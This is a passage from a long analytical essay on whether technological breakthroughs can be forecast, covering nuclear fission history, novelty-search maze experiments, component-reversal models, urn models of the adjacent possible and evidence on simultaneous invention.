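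Rescher accepted that one can sometimes predict that scientists will solve a problem, but denied that one can predict the details, because forecasts trade detail against security. Someone who estimates a tree's height at 25 feet can be fairly sure that it is between 20 and 30, and almost certain that it is between 15 and 35. In the same way, "something will replace the vacuum tube" is a safer forecast than "a device made from a semiconductor will replace the vacuum tube", which is much safer than a forecast of two gold contacts on a piece of germanium. Added detail can never make a forecast more probable, but a vague forecast may still be precise enough to act on. Mervin Kelly set up his group at Bell Labs on the basis of something like the semiconductor forecast.

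Rescher also held that the more important an innovation is, the less predictable it is, partly because unpredictability contributes to importance. If he meant this as a definition, it is circular in the same way as calling a breakthrough orthogonal because it surprised the experts. As a historical claim it is doubtful, since few innovations have been more important than the transistor, and Kelly foresaw it in outline.

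### Nuclear energy

In 1914 H. G. Wells published *The World Set Free*, a novel in which a scientist learns in 1933 how to release the energy of atoms, and aircraft later drop "atomic bombs" on cities. Wells had read the chemist Frederick Soddy's popular book about radium, which explained how much energy radioactive atoms contain, but he did not know how anyone could release it quickly. His bombs contain an imaginary element, Carolinum, and unlike any real weapon they go on exploding for weeks.

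Wells's success shows that a person can describe an invention, and roughly its effect on the world, without knowing how to make it. It does not show that he could tell which of his ideas would work, since he had also imagined a time machine and a substance that blocks gravity.

The best-known denial came from Rutherford, who probably knew more about the atomic nucleus than anyone else alive. In a speech in September 1933 he said that anyone who expected to get power from the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". He had good reasons. The year before, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium nuclei in Rutherford's laboratory by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts, far more than the proton carried, but nearly all the protons missed. If each proton carries half a million electronvolts and one in 100 million hits a nucleus, the machine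 uses about three million times as much energy as it releases. Robert Millikan, an American physicist and Nobel laureate, also thought it highly improbable that atoms held much energy people could use.

In London, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, who had read Wells's novel in 1932, saw a newspaper report of Rutherford's speech. That autumn he realised that the calculation assumed a machine had to supply every projectile. Neutrons carry no charge, so a nucleus does not repel them. If some element gave off two neutrons for every one it absorbed, the reaction could supply its own projectiles.

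If each neutron produces on average k new ones, one neutron becomes about k^n after n rounds. When k is 0.9, the reaction dies out after about ten neutrons in total. When k is 2, eighty rounds produce about 10^24 neutrons, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. If the chain can sustain itself, the low hit rate that had persuaded Rutherford no longer matters.

Szilard applied for a patent in 1934 without knowing which element would work, though he considered beryllium promising. After years of disappointing experiments, he wrote to the British Admiralty in December 1938 suggesting that it withdraw the patent. That month, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nuclei had split. The first reactor ran in Chicago four years later.

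Rutherford's was an insider forecast, because it extrapolated from his programme's own methods and its own measure, the energy gained per projectile. But logic did not force him to make it. He had predicted the neutron, the particle that the chain reaction needed, and Chadwick had found it eighteen months before the speech. The chemist Ida Noddack even suggested nuclear fission in 1934, when she proposed that uranium nuclei might break into several large pieces, but other researchers took little notice. Different people had therefore thought of the chain reaction and fission by the end of 1934, but nobody put the two ideas together until 1939.

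### Options that nobody has thought of

The philosopher Kyle Stanford has described a related difficulty, the problem of unconceived alternatives. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), he argues that scientists have repeatedly accepted the best theory they could think of, while failing to think of another that the evidence supported equally well and that later scientists accepted. He infers that today's scientists are probably in the same position. Stanford asks whether we should believe current theories, but the problem also affects anyone who forecasts by listing the possibilities and giving each a probability.

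The probabilities of a complete list of mutually exclusive options must add up to 1. Suppose a physicist in early 1933 had listed three possibilities for the first practical source of atomic power: bombardment with protons, bombardment with the heavier alpha particles, and no such source in the twentieth century. If she had given them 5%, 5% and 90%, she would have ruled out a chain reaction without ever considering it, because those three probabilities already add up to 1.

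The usual fix is to add a catch-all option, "something else". If she gives it 20%, taken from the other three, she has room for surprises. When Szilard explains his idea, she can move part of the 20% to the chain reaction and leave the other options unchanged. She can reasonably base the size of the catch-all on past experience. If the eventual solution was missing from the experts' list in 10 of 40 similar cases, 25% is a sensible starting point. Ballor similarly writes that one can predict statistically that radical innovations will occur without knowing what they will be.

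New evidence is harder to deal with. To update a probability, a forecaster has to know how likely the evidence would be under each option, and for "something else" nobody can say. Suppose option A has a probability of 0.6, option B has 0.3 and the catch-all has 0.1. A test then gives a result that had a 0.2 chance of occurring if A is right and a 0.1 chance if B is right. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of A is

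0.6 × 0.2 / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.1 × x),

where x is the chance of the result if the answer is something else. If x is 0, A rises to 80%. If x is 1, it falls to 48%. The forecaster cannot tell whether the test has counted for A or against it, although it clearly favours A over B.

A catch-all therefore helps a forecaster avoid overconfidence, but it does not help anyone decide what to build, because nobody can divide its probability among particular devices or order equipment for it. A laboratory facing a 25% chance of "something else" can probably do no better than leave some of its money uncommitted.

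### What survives of Popper's second step

Step 2 as Popper wrote it is too strong, because people have predicted the growth of scientific knowledge by rational methods, as Rutherford did with the neutron. A defensible version would be:

*Nobody can give a detailed and well-supported description of a future discovery if it depends on a concept that nobody has yet formed.*

The revised step is close to being true by definition, but it applies to historical cases. In 1890, before the discovery of radioactivity, nobody could have described a uranium reactor, but by 1934 someone could have. The revised step also allows people to predict that someone will solve a problem, describe what an invention will do, propose a mechanism made from existing concepts, and attach a probability to any of these.

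With step 2 revised this way, step 3 supports only the conclusion that nobody can predict in detail the parts of history that depend on discoveries of this kind. McDonough finds a further gap between steps 1 and 2, since step 1 is about human knowledge and step 2 only about scientific knowledge. He uses this gap to defend Oswald Spengler, who claimed to grasp the destiny of cultures by intuition. His defence does not help technology forecasters, because no one has shown that such intuition can supply a design.

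The revised step gives the forecasting claim little support, because it applies to everyone equally. Nobody inside or outside Goodyear's programme could have written down the recipe for vulcanised rubber in advance. The argument also cannot explain why members of one programme miss what people elsewhere already know. The engine manufacturers who ignored the Rome meeting of 1935, for example, had every concept they needed to see that the propeller was approaching a limit.

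## Why aiming at a goal can miss the steps that lead to it

The engine manufacturers who ignored the Rome meeting had spent decades improving piston engines part by part, and many of the improvements worked. Research on how people or computer programs search for a good design among many possible ones helps explain how such success can keep people from finding something better.

### Local search on a rugged landscape

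Suppose an engine has three parts, each with an old and a new version, and scores 5 with all the old parts. If each new part adds 1 to the score regardless of the others, an engineer who changes one part at a time and keeps whatever helps will reach the best engine, which scores 8, whatever order he works in.

Now suppose the new parts work well only with one another. The old engine scores 5, an engine with one new part scores 3, one with two scores 4, and one with all three scores 9. The engineer tries each new part in turn, sees the score fall to 3, and puts the old part back. He concludes, correctly, that no single new part improves the old engine, so he never tries all three together.

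In MIT Sloan Management Review, Fleming and Sorenson call the first kind of design modular and the second coupled. They picture all possible designs as points on a landscape, with the better ones higher up. Inventors who don't understand how the parts interact are searching in fog, so they take small steps and keep going uphill. This works if the landscape has a single peak, like Mount Fuji. Strong coupling makes the landscape rugged, like the Alps, and inventors who only go uphill end up on whichever small hill is nearest.

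There can be many such hills. A design with ten two-way choices has 1,024 versions, each with ten neighbours that differ from it in one choice. If the parts interact so strongly that the scores are effectively random, each version has a one in eleven chance of beating all its neighbours, so there will be about 93 peaks. The parts of real designs rarely interact that strongly, but some come close. For example, an impurity of ten parts in a billion can change the electrical resistance of silicon by a factor of more than 10,000.

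Fleming and Sorenson describe two ways to find a better design when small changes no longer help. One is to try a huge number of combinations, as Thomas Edison's laboratory did with about 1,000 mixtures of filament, vacuum, voltage and bulb shape. This requires cheap trials and a clear test, and Edison had both because he only had to see how long each bulb stayed lit.

Inventors can also use science as a map. Lord Kelvin published the basic idea of inkjet printing in 1867, and IBM, Sperry Rand, Stanford University and Xerox later spent millions on it without producing a reliable machine. The ink's chemistry, the layout of the heating elements and the shape of the electrical pulse all affected one another. After John Vaught, a technician at Hewlett-Packard, made a first breakthrough, his colleagues read physics journals on how bubbles form in very hot liquids, consulted friends at the California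 Institute of Technology and simulated the rest. Once they knew that bubbles were the problem, they could look up physics that printer engineers would not have learned by adjusting nozzles.

### The maze experiment

The computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley think the problem is more fundamental than small steps. Their 2011 paper, *Abandoning Objectives*, describes an experiment in which a program that ignored its goal reached it far more often than one that pursued it.

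The task was to get a simulated robot through a maze within a fixed time. A small neural network, a simple computer model loosely based on brain cells, controlled each robot. Six sensors measured the distance to the nearest walls, and four more detected the rough direction of the exit. The network used these readings to turn the robot and drive it forward.

The program began with very simple networks and had each one drive a robot. It recorded where each robot stopped, scored its network, and bred new networks from those with the highest scores, making random changes and sometimes adding connections. A run ended when a robot stopped within five units of the exit or when the program had tested 250,000 robots.

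Only the scoring differed between the groups. In the first, the score was

f = b − d,

where d is the straight-line distance from the robot's final position to the exit and b is a constant that keeps the score positive. In the second, called novelty search, the score depended on how far the robot had stopped from where other robots had stopped:

ρ = (d₁² + d₂² + … + d_k²) / k,

where d₁ to d_k are the distances to the k nearest stopping points, taken from the current robots and from an archive of earlier ones that had been unusual in their time. If k is 3 and those distances are 2, 3 and 4, the score is about 9.7. A robot that stops one unit from each of three others scores only 1. The exit played no part in this score, although the program still checked whether each robot had reached it. A third group received random scores, to show how much luck alone could achieve.

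| Runs solved, out of 40 | Nearness to exit | Novelty | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier maze | 40 | 40 | 21 |
| Harder maze | 3 | 39 | 4 |

On the harder maze, rewarding robots for getting close to the exit worked no better than scoring them at random, because a dead end runs close to the exit but is blocked by a wall. Suppose a robot's score is 300 minus its final distance from the exit. A robot that stops in the dead end, 20 units from the exit, scores 280. Another finds the real route, which starts by leading away from the exit, but stops 150 units from it and scores 150. The program is much more likely to breed from the first robot, whose descendants can get no closer without going through the wall. Lehman and Stanley call this kind of goal a deceptive objective, one where steps that look like progress lead away from the solution.

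Novelty search avoids the trap because once several robots have stopped in the dead end, another that stops there scores almost nothing, while one that gets a little way along the real route scores well. Robots can reach new places only by avoiding walls and turning corners, so the program also ends up breeding robots that steer better.

The result held up in *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2022), which reports 50 runs on each of three mazes. The program that rewarded closeness to the goal never solved either of the two harder mazes, while novelty search solved the hardest one 14 times.

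Lehman and Stanley also evolved neural networks to make a two-legged robot walk. When they rewarded distance, more than 40% of the runs ended with robots that took fewer than four steps. Early robots all fall over, so rewarding distance favours a robot that falls a long way forward over one that has begun to swing its legs, even though walking depends on that swing. The best walker from novelty search covered 13.7 metres, compared with 6.8 metres for the best from rewarding distance.

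They conclude that the fault may lie in pursuing the objective at all. In the maze, though, the fault lay in how the program measured progress towards it. If the program had scored robots by the distance left to travel along the corridors, the dead end would have scored badly and the real route well, without any change to the goal. Measuring that distance requires a map of the maze. Inventors don't have a complete map, but they sometimes have a partial one. Fuel consumption at 250 miles per hour was a deceptive measure for anyone looking for the best future aircraft engine, but aerodynamicists knew enough about higher speeds to correct it.

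### From mazes to inventions

A stepping stone is an earlier result that a later invention needs, whether or not anyone sought it for that purpose. In *Questioning Objectives*, the first chapter of *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, Stanley and Lehman (2015) argue that the stepping stones to great discoveries often seem unrelated to those discoveries, so people who think only of the goal will overlook them.

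Vacuum tubes are their main example. Early computers needed thousands of them, but the people who developed the tubes were working on radio, and nothing in the idea of computation suggests pumping the air out of a glass bulb. Microwave ovens have a similar history. Engineers built magnetrons to generate microwaves for radar, and in 1946 Percy Spencer noticed that one had melted the chocolate in his pocket.

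The best evidence beyond such anecdotes comes from Picbreeder, a website where people breed pictures. A user picks a favourite from a set of computer-generated images, the site produces variations on it, and other users can continue from any published picture. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, report that users found pictures of faces, cars and butterflies. Most of the pictures just before these looked nothing like the final object, and users who set out to breed a particular thing often failed. When researchers gave the same software one of the finished pictures as a target, it could not effectively breed that picture again. This is closer to invention than the maze is, because people chose the steps for their own reasons. However, a Picbreeder picture counts as a success only because someone recognised something in it. Users could end up with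 any object, but a surgeon looking for a bullet has to find the bullet.

The book's boldest statement is a hypothesis, quoted in FoAM's reading notes, *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*: "Almost no prerequisite to any major invention was invented with that invention in mind." Nobody has counted prerequisites in quite this way, but most of the events in Project Hindsight, and about 30% of those in TRACES, were work with a practical aim. "Almost no" is therefore too strong unless one counts only the oldest prerequisites. It almost has to be true of those, since nobody working with glass in ancient times could have had the X-ray tube in mind.

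The hypothesis is also about an invention's prerequisites rather than the invention. Stanley and Lehman accept that objectives work well when the goal is only one stepping stone away, as the transistor roughly was for Bell Labs by 1945. So even if the hypothesis were true of every invention, insiders might still foresee the last step, which is often the one a funder cares about.

### The Moon landing

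In *Review Essay*, the blogger kingcnut raises the Moon landing as an obvious counterexample, because it was about as ambitious as a goal can be and the people who aimed at it succeeded. kingcnut answers that NASA could break most of the task into engineering problems. Nobody could do that in 1865, when Jules Verne wrote, not entirely seriously, about firing people into space from a giant cannon.

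The record supports this for the 1960s. According to *Planning for a Lunar Journey*, a history of the American decision, NASA's planners chose a landing as their next goal in mid-1959, almost two years before President Kennedy did. In 1961 they could tell him that it was technically feasible by 1967, given approval and enough money. H. E. Ross had described the technical requirements in a 1948 paper to the British Interplanetary Society, including the manoeuvre in lunar orbit that NASA debated fourteen years later. Military planners had also found no inherent technical obstacle, although they were far too optimistic about time and cost. In one 1958 plan, the Air Force promised a landing by the end of 1965 for $1.5 billion. NASA's estimate of 1967 was two years too early, a small error for such a project.

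The earlier history fits the stepping-stone argument less well. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, Robert Goddard and Hermann Oberth developed the theory of modern rocketry decades before anyone could reach the Moon, and all three assumed that rockets would carry people. Oberth said that Verne's novel started him thinking about rockets for space travel. His work led to the founding of a German rocket society that pioneered liquid-fuelled rockets. The army took over the society's experiments in the early 1930s and later built the V-2. The army wanted weapons rather than space travel, but some of the main prerequisites came from people who had a distant and wildly ambitious goal, and who got the idea from a book that was wrong about the method.

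The book's argument therefore depends on what "ambitious" means. As kingcnut presents it, Stanley and Lehman hold that every ambitious goal is deceptive, because a goal with an obvious path would not be ambitious. If that is the definition, the Moon landing was not an ambitious goal in 1961, and the argument amounts only to the claim that people can't follow a path they can't see. If "ambitious" has its ordinary meaning of large and difficult, then some ambitious goals, such as the Moon landing, are not deceptive, and someone has to find out which ones are.

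### How far novelty search reaches

Novelty search also has limits, and Lehman and Stanley tested several of them. When they removed two of the harder maze's outer walls, novelty search solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, not significantly better than the 2 of 100 for the program that rewarded closeness to the goal. A robot could now earn a high score by wandering into empty space in a slightly different direction from the others, without learning anything about corridors.

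They also tested the methods on 360 random mazes of varying difficulty. Novelty search solved more of them than either of the other methods, but all three got worse as the route to the exit grew longer. None reliably solved more than a few of the mazes whose shortest route was over 80 squares.

It isn't clear whether technology is more like the closed maze or the open one. Stanley and Lehman argue that it is like the closed maze, because physics rules out most of what inventors might try. Physics does rule out most of it, but still allows an enormous number of useless new things. For example, an inventor can glue any two objects together and get something nobody has made before.

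The time and resources each trial takes matter even more. When novelty search solved the harder maze, it needed about 35,000 simulated robots on average. Frank Whittle took seven years to get from a patent application to one running jet engine. A search that needs thousands of failures is practical for simulated robots, and perhaps for chemicals that a machine can screen, but not for jet engines.

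Stanley and Lehman know that novelty is too weak a filter, and they suggest that researchers follow what is interesting instead. According to FoAM's notes, they define interesting ideas as those that open up new possibilities. kingcnut adds that Jeff Clune's team has tried using a language model to judge which tasks are interesting, reasoning that it learned from text written by people who know what is interesting. Whether a person or a model makes this judgement, it is a forecast that one stepping stone will lead to more possibilities than another, even if it does not name a destination.

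### Components that become useful later

Fink, Reeves and colleagues (2016), in *Serendipity and strategy in rapid innovation*, worked out when such a forecast is possible. They treat every product as a recipe, a fixed set of components needed to make it. A component's usefulness is the number of products one can make with it but not without it. This number can rise as one collects other components, and it rises much faster for some components than for others.

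In a word game that illustrates the problem, players collect one letter per turn from A, E, N, R, S and T, and can then use it as often as they like. The dictionary has only thirteen words: AN, AS, AT, RAN, NEST, RENT, REST, ENTER, RESET, SNEER, STEER, TENSE and SERENE. With three letters or fewer, players can make only AN, AS, AT and RAN. All four words contain A and none contains E, so A is the most useful letter at this stage and E is the least. With all six letters, E becomes the most useful, appearing in nine words, and A becomes the least useful, appearing in four. N, R, S and T appear in eight words each.

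An impatient player always takes the letter that immediately adds the most words. A patient player takes the letters in order of how useful they are in the complete set. If both break ties alphabetically, their scores are as follows:

| Letters collected | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impatient (A, N, R, S, E, T): words | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 13 |
| Patient (E, N, R, S, T, A): words | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 9 | 13 |

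After three turns the patient player has no words, and a funder judging by results would back the other player. But after five turns the patient player has nearly twice as many words as the other. Picking E first would look like luck to someone who had not seen the dictionary.

I chose these words to produce a reversal, and real English has very few. Fink and colleagues examined 79,258 English words and found that the letters hardly change rank as one collects more of them, so patience makes almost no difference. They found more reversals among 381 ingredients used in 56,498 recipes, and many among 993 tools used to build 1,158 software products. In cooking, the impatient strategy led by a factor of two at first, and the patient one later led by the same factor. In software, the impatient strategy led by a factor of about ten at first but later lost its lead.

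Reversals happen because complex products need many components at once. If a cook's stock of ingredients grows from n to n′, the number of recipes with s ingredients that use a particular one grows on average as

u(n′, s) ≈ u(n, s) × (n′/n)^(s−1).

Cocoa tends to appear in simple recipes and cayenne in complicated ones. In a kitchen with 127 ingredients, cocoa is in 89 of the possible recipes and cayenne in 43. In a kitchen with all 381, cocoa is in 4,801 and cayenne in 7,950. Cayenne overtakes cocoa because tripling the number of ingredients multiplies the two-ingredient recipes that contain a particular ingredient by 3, and the five-ingredient recipes that contain it by 81.

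Fink and colleagues then show that a cook in the small kitchen could have predicted this. Applied to the recipes the cook can already make, the formula forecasts 3,569 recipes for cayenne and 1,485 for cocoa. Both numbers are much too low, but they correctly predict that cayenne, the less useful ingredient in the small kitchen, will overtake cocoa. This is fully an insider forecast because it uses only present experience.

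The forecast of a reversal also depends on one cayenne recipe in the small kitchen. That recipe has eight ingredients, so the formula multiplies it by 3⁷, or 2,187. Without it, the forecast for cayenne drops to 1,382, below the forecast for cocoa, and the cook would not have expected a reversal.

The method also fails for a component that has not yet been useful. A player with A, E and N can make only AN. Because E is in no word so far, the formula multiplies a usefulness of zero and predicts that E will never be useful. A component that the player lacks, or that nobody has invented, has no record to extrapolate from. Vacuum tubes had many uses in 1930, but none was in a computer, and counting radio sets would not have suggested that use.

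The comparison of the two strategies has a similar weakness, because its rankings came from the complete catalogues. Real inventors have no complete catalogue, and the list of components keeps growing. Fink and colleagues have shown that some apparent serendipity is predictable in principle, for components that people already use in moderately complex products. This can help a software company choose which tools to learn, but it is much less useful to someone looking for a breakthrough like the semiconductor.

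### The adjacent possible

The biologist Stuart Kauffman uses the term "the adjacent possible" for everything that can be made in one step from what exists now. Each time someone makes one of these things, further things come within one step, so the set can grow. Kauffman first applied the idea to molecules and living things, and others later extended it to technology.

*The dynamics of correlated novelties* (Tria, Loreto and colleagues, 2013) models how one novelty opens up the possibility of others, and the model makes testable predictions. It starts with an urn of balls, each a different colour. At every step, someone draws a ball at random, writes down its colour, and puts it back with ρ extra balls of the same colour, which makes familiar things more likely to come up again. If the colour has never come up before, the person also adds ν + 1 balls in entirely new colours, which represent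 the possibilities that the novelty has opened up.

When ν is smaller than ρ, the number of different colours seen after N draws grows roughly as

D ∝ N^(ν/ρ).

If ν is 1 and ρ is 2, a hundred times as many draws produce about ten times as many colours, so new colours keep appearing, but more and more slowly. If ν is larger than ρ, they appear at a steady rate. *Dynamics on expanding spaces* (2017) describes an earlier urn model in which one novelty does not help bring about another, and the number of colours grows only as the logarithm of N. In that model, a hundred times as many draws add a fixed number of colours, however many colours there were before.

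Tria and colleagues compared their model with records of words in texts, songs people played online, edits to Wikipedia and tags on things like photographs. All four showed the kind of growth the model predicts. Novelties also came in clusters. For example, songs by the same writer came closer together than in shuffled copies of the records. A second version of the model, in which drawing a colour makes related colours more likely, reproduces this clustering.

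None of these novelties is an invention. A song counts as new when a listener first plays it, even if it is fifty years old. Tria and colleagues acknowledge that they leave how new things are made, by recombination or otherwise, in a "black box". Their data also cover only what people did, not the possibilities they passed over, so the evidence for an expanding adjacent possible is indirect.

Someone who has watched the urn for long enough can estimate ν/ρ and predict how many new colours the next thousand draws will bring, but not what those colours will be, because some of them are not in the urn yet. The clustering suggests looking near recent novelties. Members of a research programme already look roughly there, so it doesn't help them predict a breakthrough from somewhere else.

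Tria and colleagues add that an innovation too far ahead of its time cannot take hold. Their example is sharing videos online when connections ran at 14.4 kilobits per second. At that speed, a one-minute clip at a modest 300 kilobits per second would have taken about 21 minutes to download. Video sharing was therefore outside the adjacent possible, but anyone who knew how fast connections were improving could have used the same calculation to estimate when it would become practical.

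## Simultaneous invention as evidence that the order of discovery is fixed

If inventors can only go one step beyond what already exists, people who start from the same place should often arrive at the same invention. There are many famous cases. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers at the US patent office for nearly the same telephone. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered how to make aluminium by dissolving its oxide in the molten mineral cryolite and passing an electric current through the solution.

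Simultaneous invention, in which two or more people independently make the same invention at about the same time, is the best evidence that breakthroughs can be foreseen. If Hall had died young, Héroult would still have invented the process that made aluminium cheap. The discovery seems to have depended more on the state of chemistry than on either man. If the state of technology determines what is discovered next, a planner who knew enough about it might be able to predict the order of discoveries.

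### The argument for a fixed order

*Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 discoveries and inventions that several people made independently, including calculus, photography and the telegraph. *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (Merton, 1963) notes that historians, lawyers, engineers and Marxists kept rediscovering that such cases occur. Merton had gone further in 1961, claiming that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples" and that those made only once need a special explanation (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*).

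The writer Kevin Kelly extended the argument to the whole history of technology in *What Technology Wants* (2010), adding evidence that separate continents went through similar sequences of inventions. The most forceful recent version is *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), by the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. It argues that people discover the technology tree rather than make it, and that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses. The paper, which ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs, concludes that full automation is inevitable.

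Their argument about the tree has four steps:

1. Several people often make the same invention independently, at about the same time.
2. This happens because an invention follows soon after its components are ready.
3. Those components are themselves inventions, which followed soon after their own components.
4. Therefore the order of the whole sequence is fixed.

### How common duplicates are

A list of duplicates leaves out everything that only one person invented, so it cannot show how common duplicates are. In *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy looked for studies that count both duplicates and single discoveries. In a 1966 survey, 1.2% of academic scientists said that someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through their projects on average, the risk of being beaten during a whole project was about 2.5%. More recently, more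 than one team worked on 2.9% of the proteins whose structures biologists determined.

Merton's defenders can reply that most duplicates leave no trace. The mathematician Jacques Hadamard wrote that he dropped a set of questions when he saw others pursuing them. Such decisions must hide some duplicates, but the protein figure avoids part of the problem because biologists usually deposit a finished structure in a confidential database before they publish. Merton's phrase "in principle" also makes his hypothesis very hard to refute, since he can count any discovery by a single author as a duplicate that was cut short.

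Important inventions have far more duplicates. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), Brian Potter looked for rivals to about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970, taken from a Wikipedia list. Of these, 105 (55%) had at least one other plausible attempt or description, and 72 (38%) had more than one success or near-success. Potter often had to judge who had copied whom, but step 1 holds for inventions of this kind.

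If someone abandons an idea and each year there is a 2% chance that somebody else completes it, the chance that nobody has done so after 20 years is 0.98²⁰, or 67%. At 10% a year, which Clancy suggests as an illustration for important ideas, it falls to 12%. He concludes that central ideas are secure but peripheral ones can be lost, and that the most vulnerable are those whose importance nobody sees until later. Potter doubts that this is a serious danger, because his list includes such inventions and duplicates are still common. He admits that this is weak evidence, since he did not count those inventions separately.

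Even a high rate of duplication does not make each invention certain. The psychologist Dean Simonton sorted 1,546 cases by how many people had made each discovery, and found that the numbers followed a Poisson distribution, the pattern that rare chance events produce. Kelly takes this as a sign that inventors are interchangeable. But the same formula also gives the chance that nobody makes the discovery. If the average number of successful inventors is μ, the chance of exactly k of them is

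P(k) = μ^k e^(−μ) / k!.

When μ is 0.9, an invention has a 41% chance of having no inventor, a 37% chance of having one, and a 23% chance of having two or more. Of the inventions that somebody makes, about 38% have two or more inventors, which is what Potter found. If his inventions followed this pattern, about two in five of those that were equally ready to be made would have had no inventor in the same period. This is only a rough model, because it treats all inventions as equally attractive and ignores people who gave up when a rival succeeded. Others may also have made the missing inventions later, but the order of discovery would then have been different.

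### When two inventions count as the same

Some of the duplicates are less alike than they look. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz had different methods of calculus, and the two astronomers who predicted Neptune calculated different orbits that happened to put the planet in the same place in 1846. Not all of the duplicates are simultaneous, either. Ogburn and Thomas's list includes a theorem about hexagons that Blaise Pascal deduced in 1639 and Friedrich Bessel in 1820.

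Kelly accepts that only the general idea of an invention is inevitable. His best example is the four-factor formula, which physicists used to calculate whether a nuclear chain reaction would sustain itself. During the Second World War, six teams in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States worked it out separately, most of them in secret. They used different notation and assumptions, and four of the teams treated the result as mere theory.

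The details can matter more than the general idea. Two German physicists at a Westinghouse laboratory in Paris invented a transistor two months after Bell Labs. According to *Progression of the Inevitable*, an earlier version of Kelly's argument, Westinghouse saw no market for it in France and closed the laboratory. An observer who correctly predicted the transistor might still not have known which country would build an industry on it.

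The inventor Danny Hillis, whom Kelly interviewed, pictures this as a funnel. Perhaps 10,000 people think electricity could provide light, 1,000 of them imagine a glowing wire in a sealed bulb, 100 work out the details, ten build a lamp that works and one gets the world to adopt it. Hillis's numbers are guesses, but the funnel helps explain why people can disagree about how inevitable the lamp was. People who call it inevitable usually mean that many people were bound to have the idea, while an investor choosing a company needs to know whose lamp will be adopted.

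### How long inventions wait

When several teams make the same discovery within a few years of each other, this shows that the last step had become possible, but not that anyone could have foreseen it decades earlier. All six teams found the four-factor formula soon after the discovery of nuclear fission, which hardly anyone had expected, so none of them could have started in 1930.

Step 2 also requires that inventions follow quickly once their components exist. In Merton's more careful version, discoveries become virtually inevitable when the knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. Kelly quotes only the first condition. An orthogonal breakthrough may fail the second for a long time, because the people who need it are working on something else and the people who could make it do not know that anyone needs it.

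In a 2026 study, Potter later used the AI model Claude to estimate when each of 166 major inventions first became possible. According to the results reproduced in (Roughly) Daily, 107 of them (64%) came within 50 years of the earliest plausible date by Claude's estimate, while 30 (18%) took more than a century and eight took more than a thousand years. The waits were much shorter after 1900. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) concludes that most inventions could not have come much earlier.

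A model made these estimates with information about when each invention appeared, which may have made the two dates closer. Even if the estimates are right, a wait of up to 50 years is long enough for the order to change. Of two inventions that became possible in 1850, either could have appeared in 1855 and the other in 1895.

Some simple devices took far longer to appear. The earliest known picture of a wheelbarrow in Europe dates from about 1250, thousands of years after the wheel was invented. The hourglass first appears in European records in the fourteenth century, although the Romans were blowing glass more than a thousand years earlier.

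The Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took "so long"?* lists technical possibility and a market as the first two conditions for any invention. The Roots of Progress also warns that anyone who thinks an invention came late must rule out every part, material and manufacturing process as the cause of the delay. The hourglass may have had to wait for well-made bulbs, a narrow neck and sand that flows evenly. It is harder to name a part that the wheelbarrow lacked. Perhaps labour was so cheap that few people wanted a wheelbarrow, but then the order of invention depended on wages as well as on components.

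### Separate continents

The best test of a fixed order would be to run history again. Societies that developed in isolation come closest to that.

Barnett and colleagues compare the Aztecs with the Spanish who arrived in 1519. After more than 10,000 years of separation, both peoples had irrigation, cities on rectangular grids, dyed cotton clothing, currency, the concept of zero, tax officials and professional armies. This suggests that many problems have only a few good solutions. But because the comparison covers only one date, it doesn't show that the two societies developed or borrowed these things in the same order.

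The archaeologist John Troeng listed 53 prehistoric innovations that arose separately in Africa, western Eurasia, and east Asia with Australia. Kelly and a statistician compared the order in which they appeared in each region and found a correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order. Adding the Americas, where only 22 of the 53 appeared, lowered the correlation to 0.85.

A correlation of 0.93 can arise even when the order of invention is far from fixed. Suppose 52 inventions fall into four eras of 13, and every region goes through the eras in the same order but makes the inventions within each era in a random order. An ordinary rank correlation between two such regions would average about 0.94. Kelly's figure is therefore good evidence that stone flakes come before sewing and sewing before metalwork. But a forecaster has to predict which of a dozen neighbouring inventions will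 come next, and the figure provides little evidence about that.

Both can be true because an invention must come after the inventions it depends on, but the technology tree sets no order between inventions on different branches. The telegraph, the electric motor and the arc lamp all need an electric current, but none of them needs either of the others, so they could have come in any of six orders. Ten such inventions could have come in more than 3.6 million orders. Step 4 therefore does not follow from step 3, even if every invention has exactly the components that history suggests.

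Wars have separated modern scientists too. During the First World War, scientists on each side cited the other side's papers 85% less. According to the research that Clancy describes, the titles of their papers also grew less alike every year until the war ended. If the next discovery were always obvious, the two sides should have kept making the same ones. The divergence might partly reflect different wartime needs. But Soviet and American mathematicians' research also diverged during the Cold War, and when contact resumed, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis learned that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on the kind of problem that had stumped him for 20 years.

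### Replies to the Mechanize essay

The most direct reply came from Luke Drago, a co-founder of Workshop Labs, in *Technocalvinism*, written for the Cosmos Institute. Barnett and colleagues include the wheel among the inventions that separate civilisations made independently, and Drago objects to this example. Mesoamericans put wheels on toys but did not build carts, wheelbarrows or potter's wheels, although the Maya had a paved road more than sixty miles long. Some historians attribute this to the lack of draught animals, but Drago answers that people can push a cart themselves.

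This is his best point, and it supports a stronger conclusion than he draws. He quotes a writer who says the Maya calendar was more accurate than the one the Spanish used. If so, carts and accurate calendars came in opposite orders on the two sides of the Atlantic, since the Maya had an excellent calendar and no carts, while Europeans had carts for thousands of years before they had a calendar as good.

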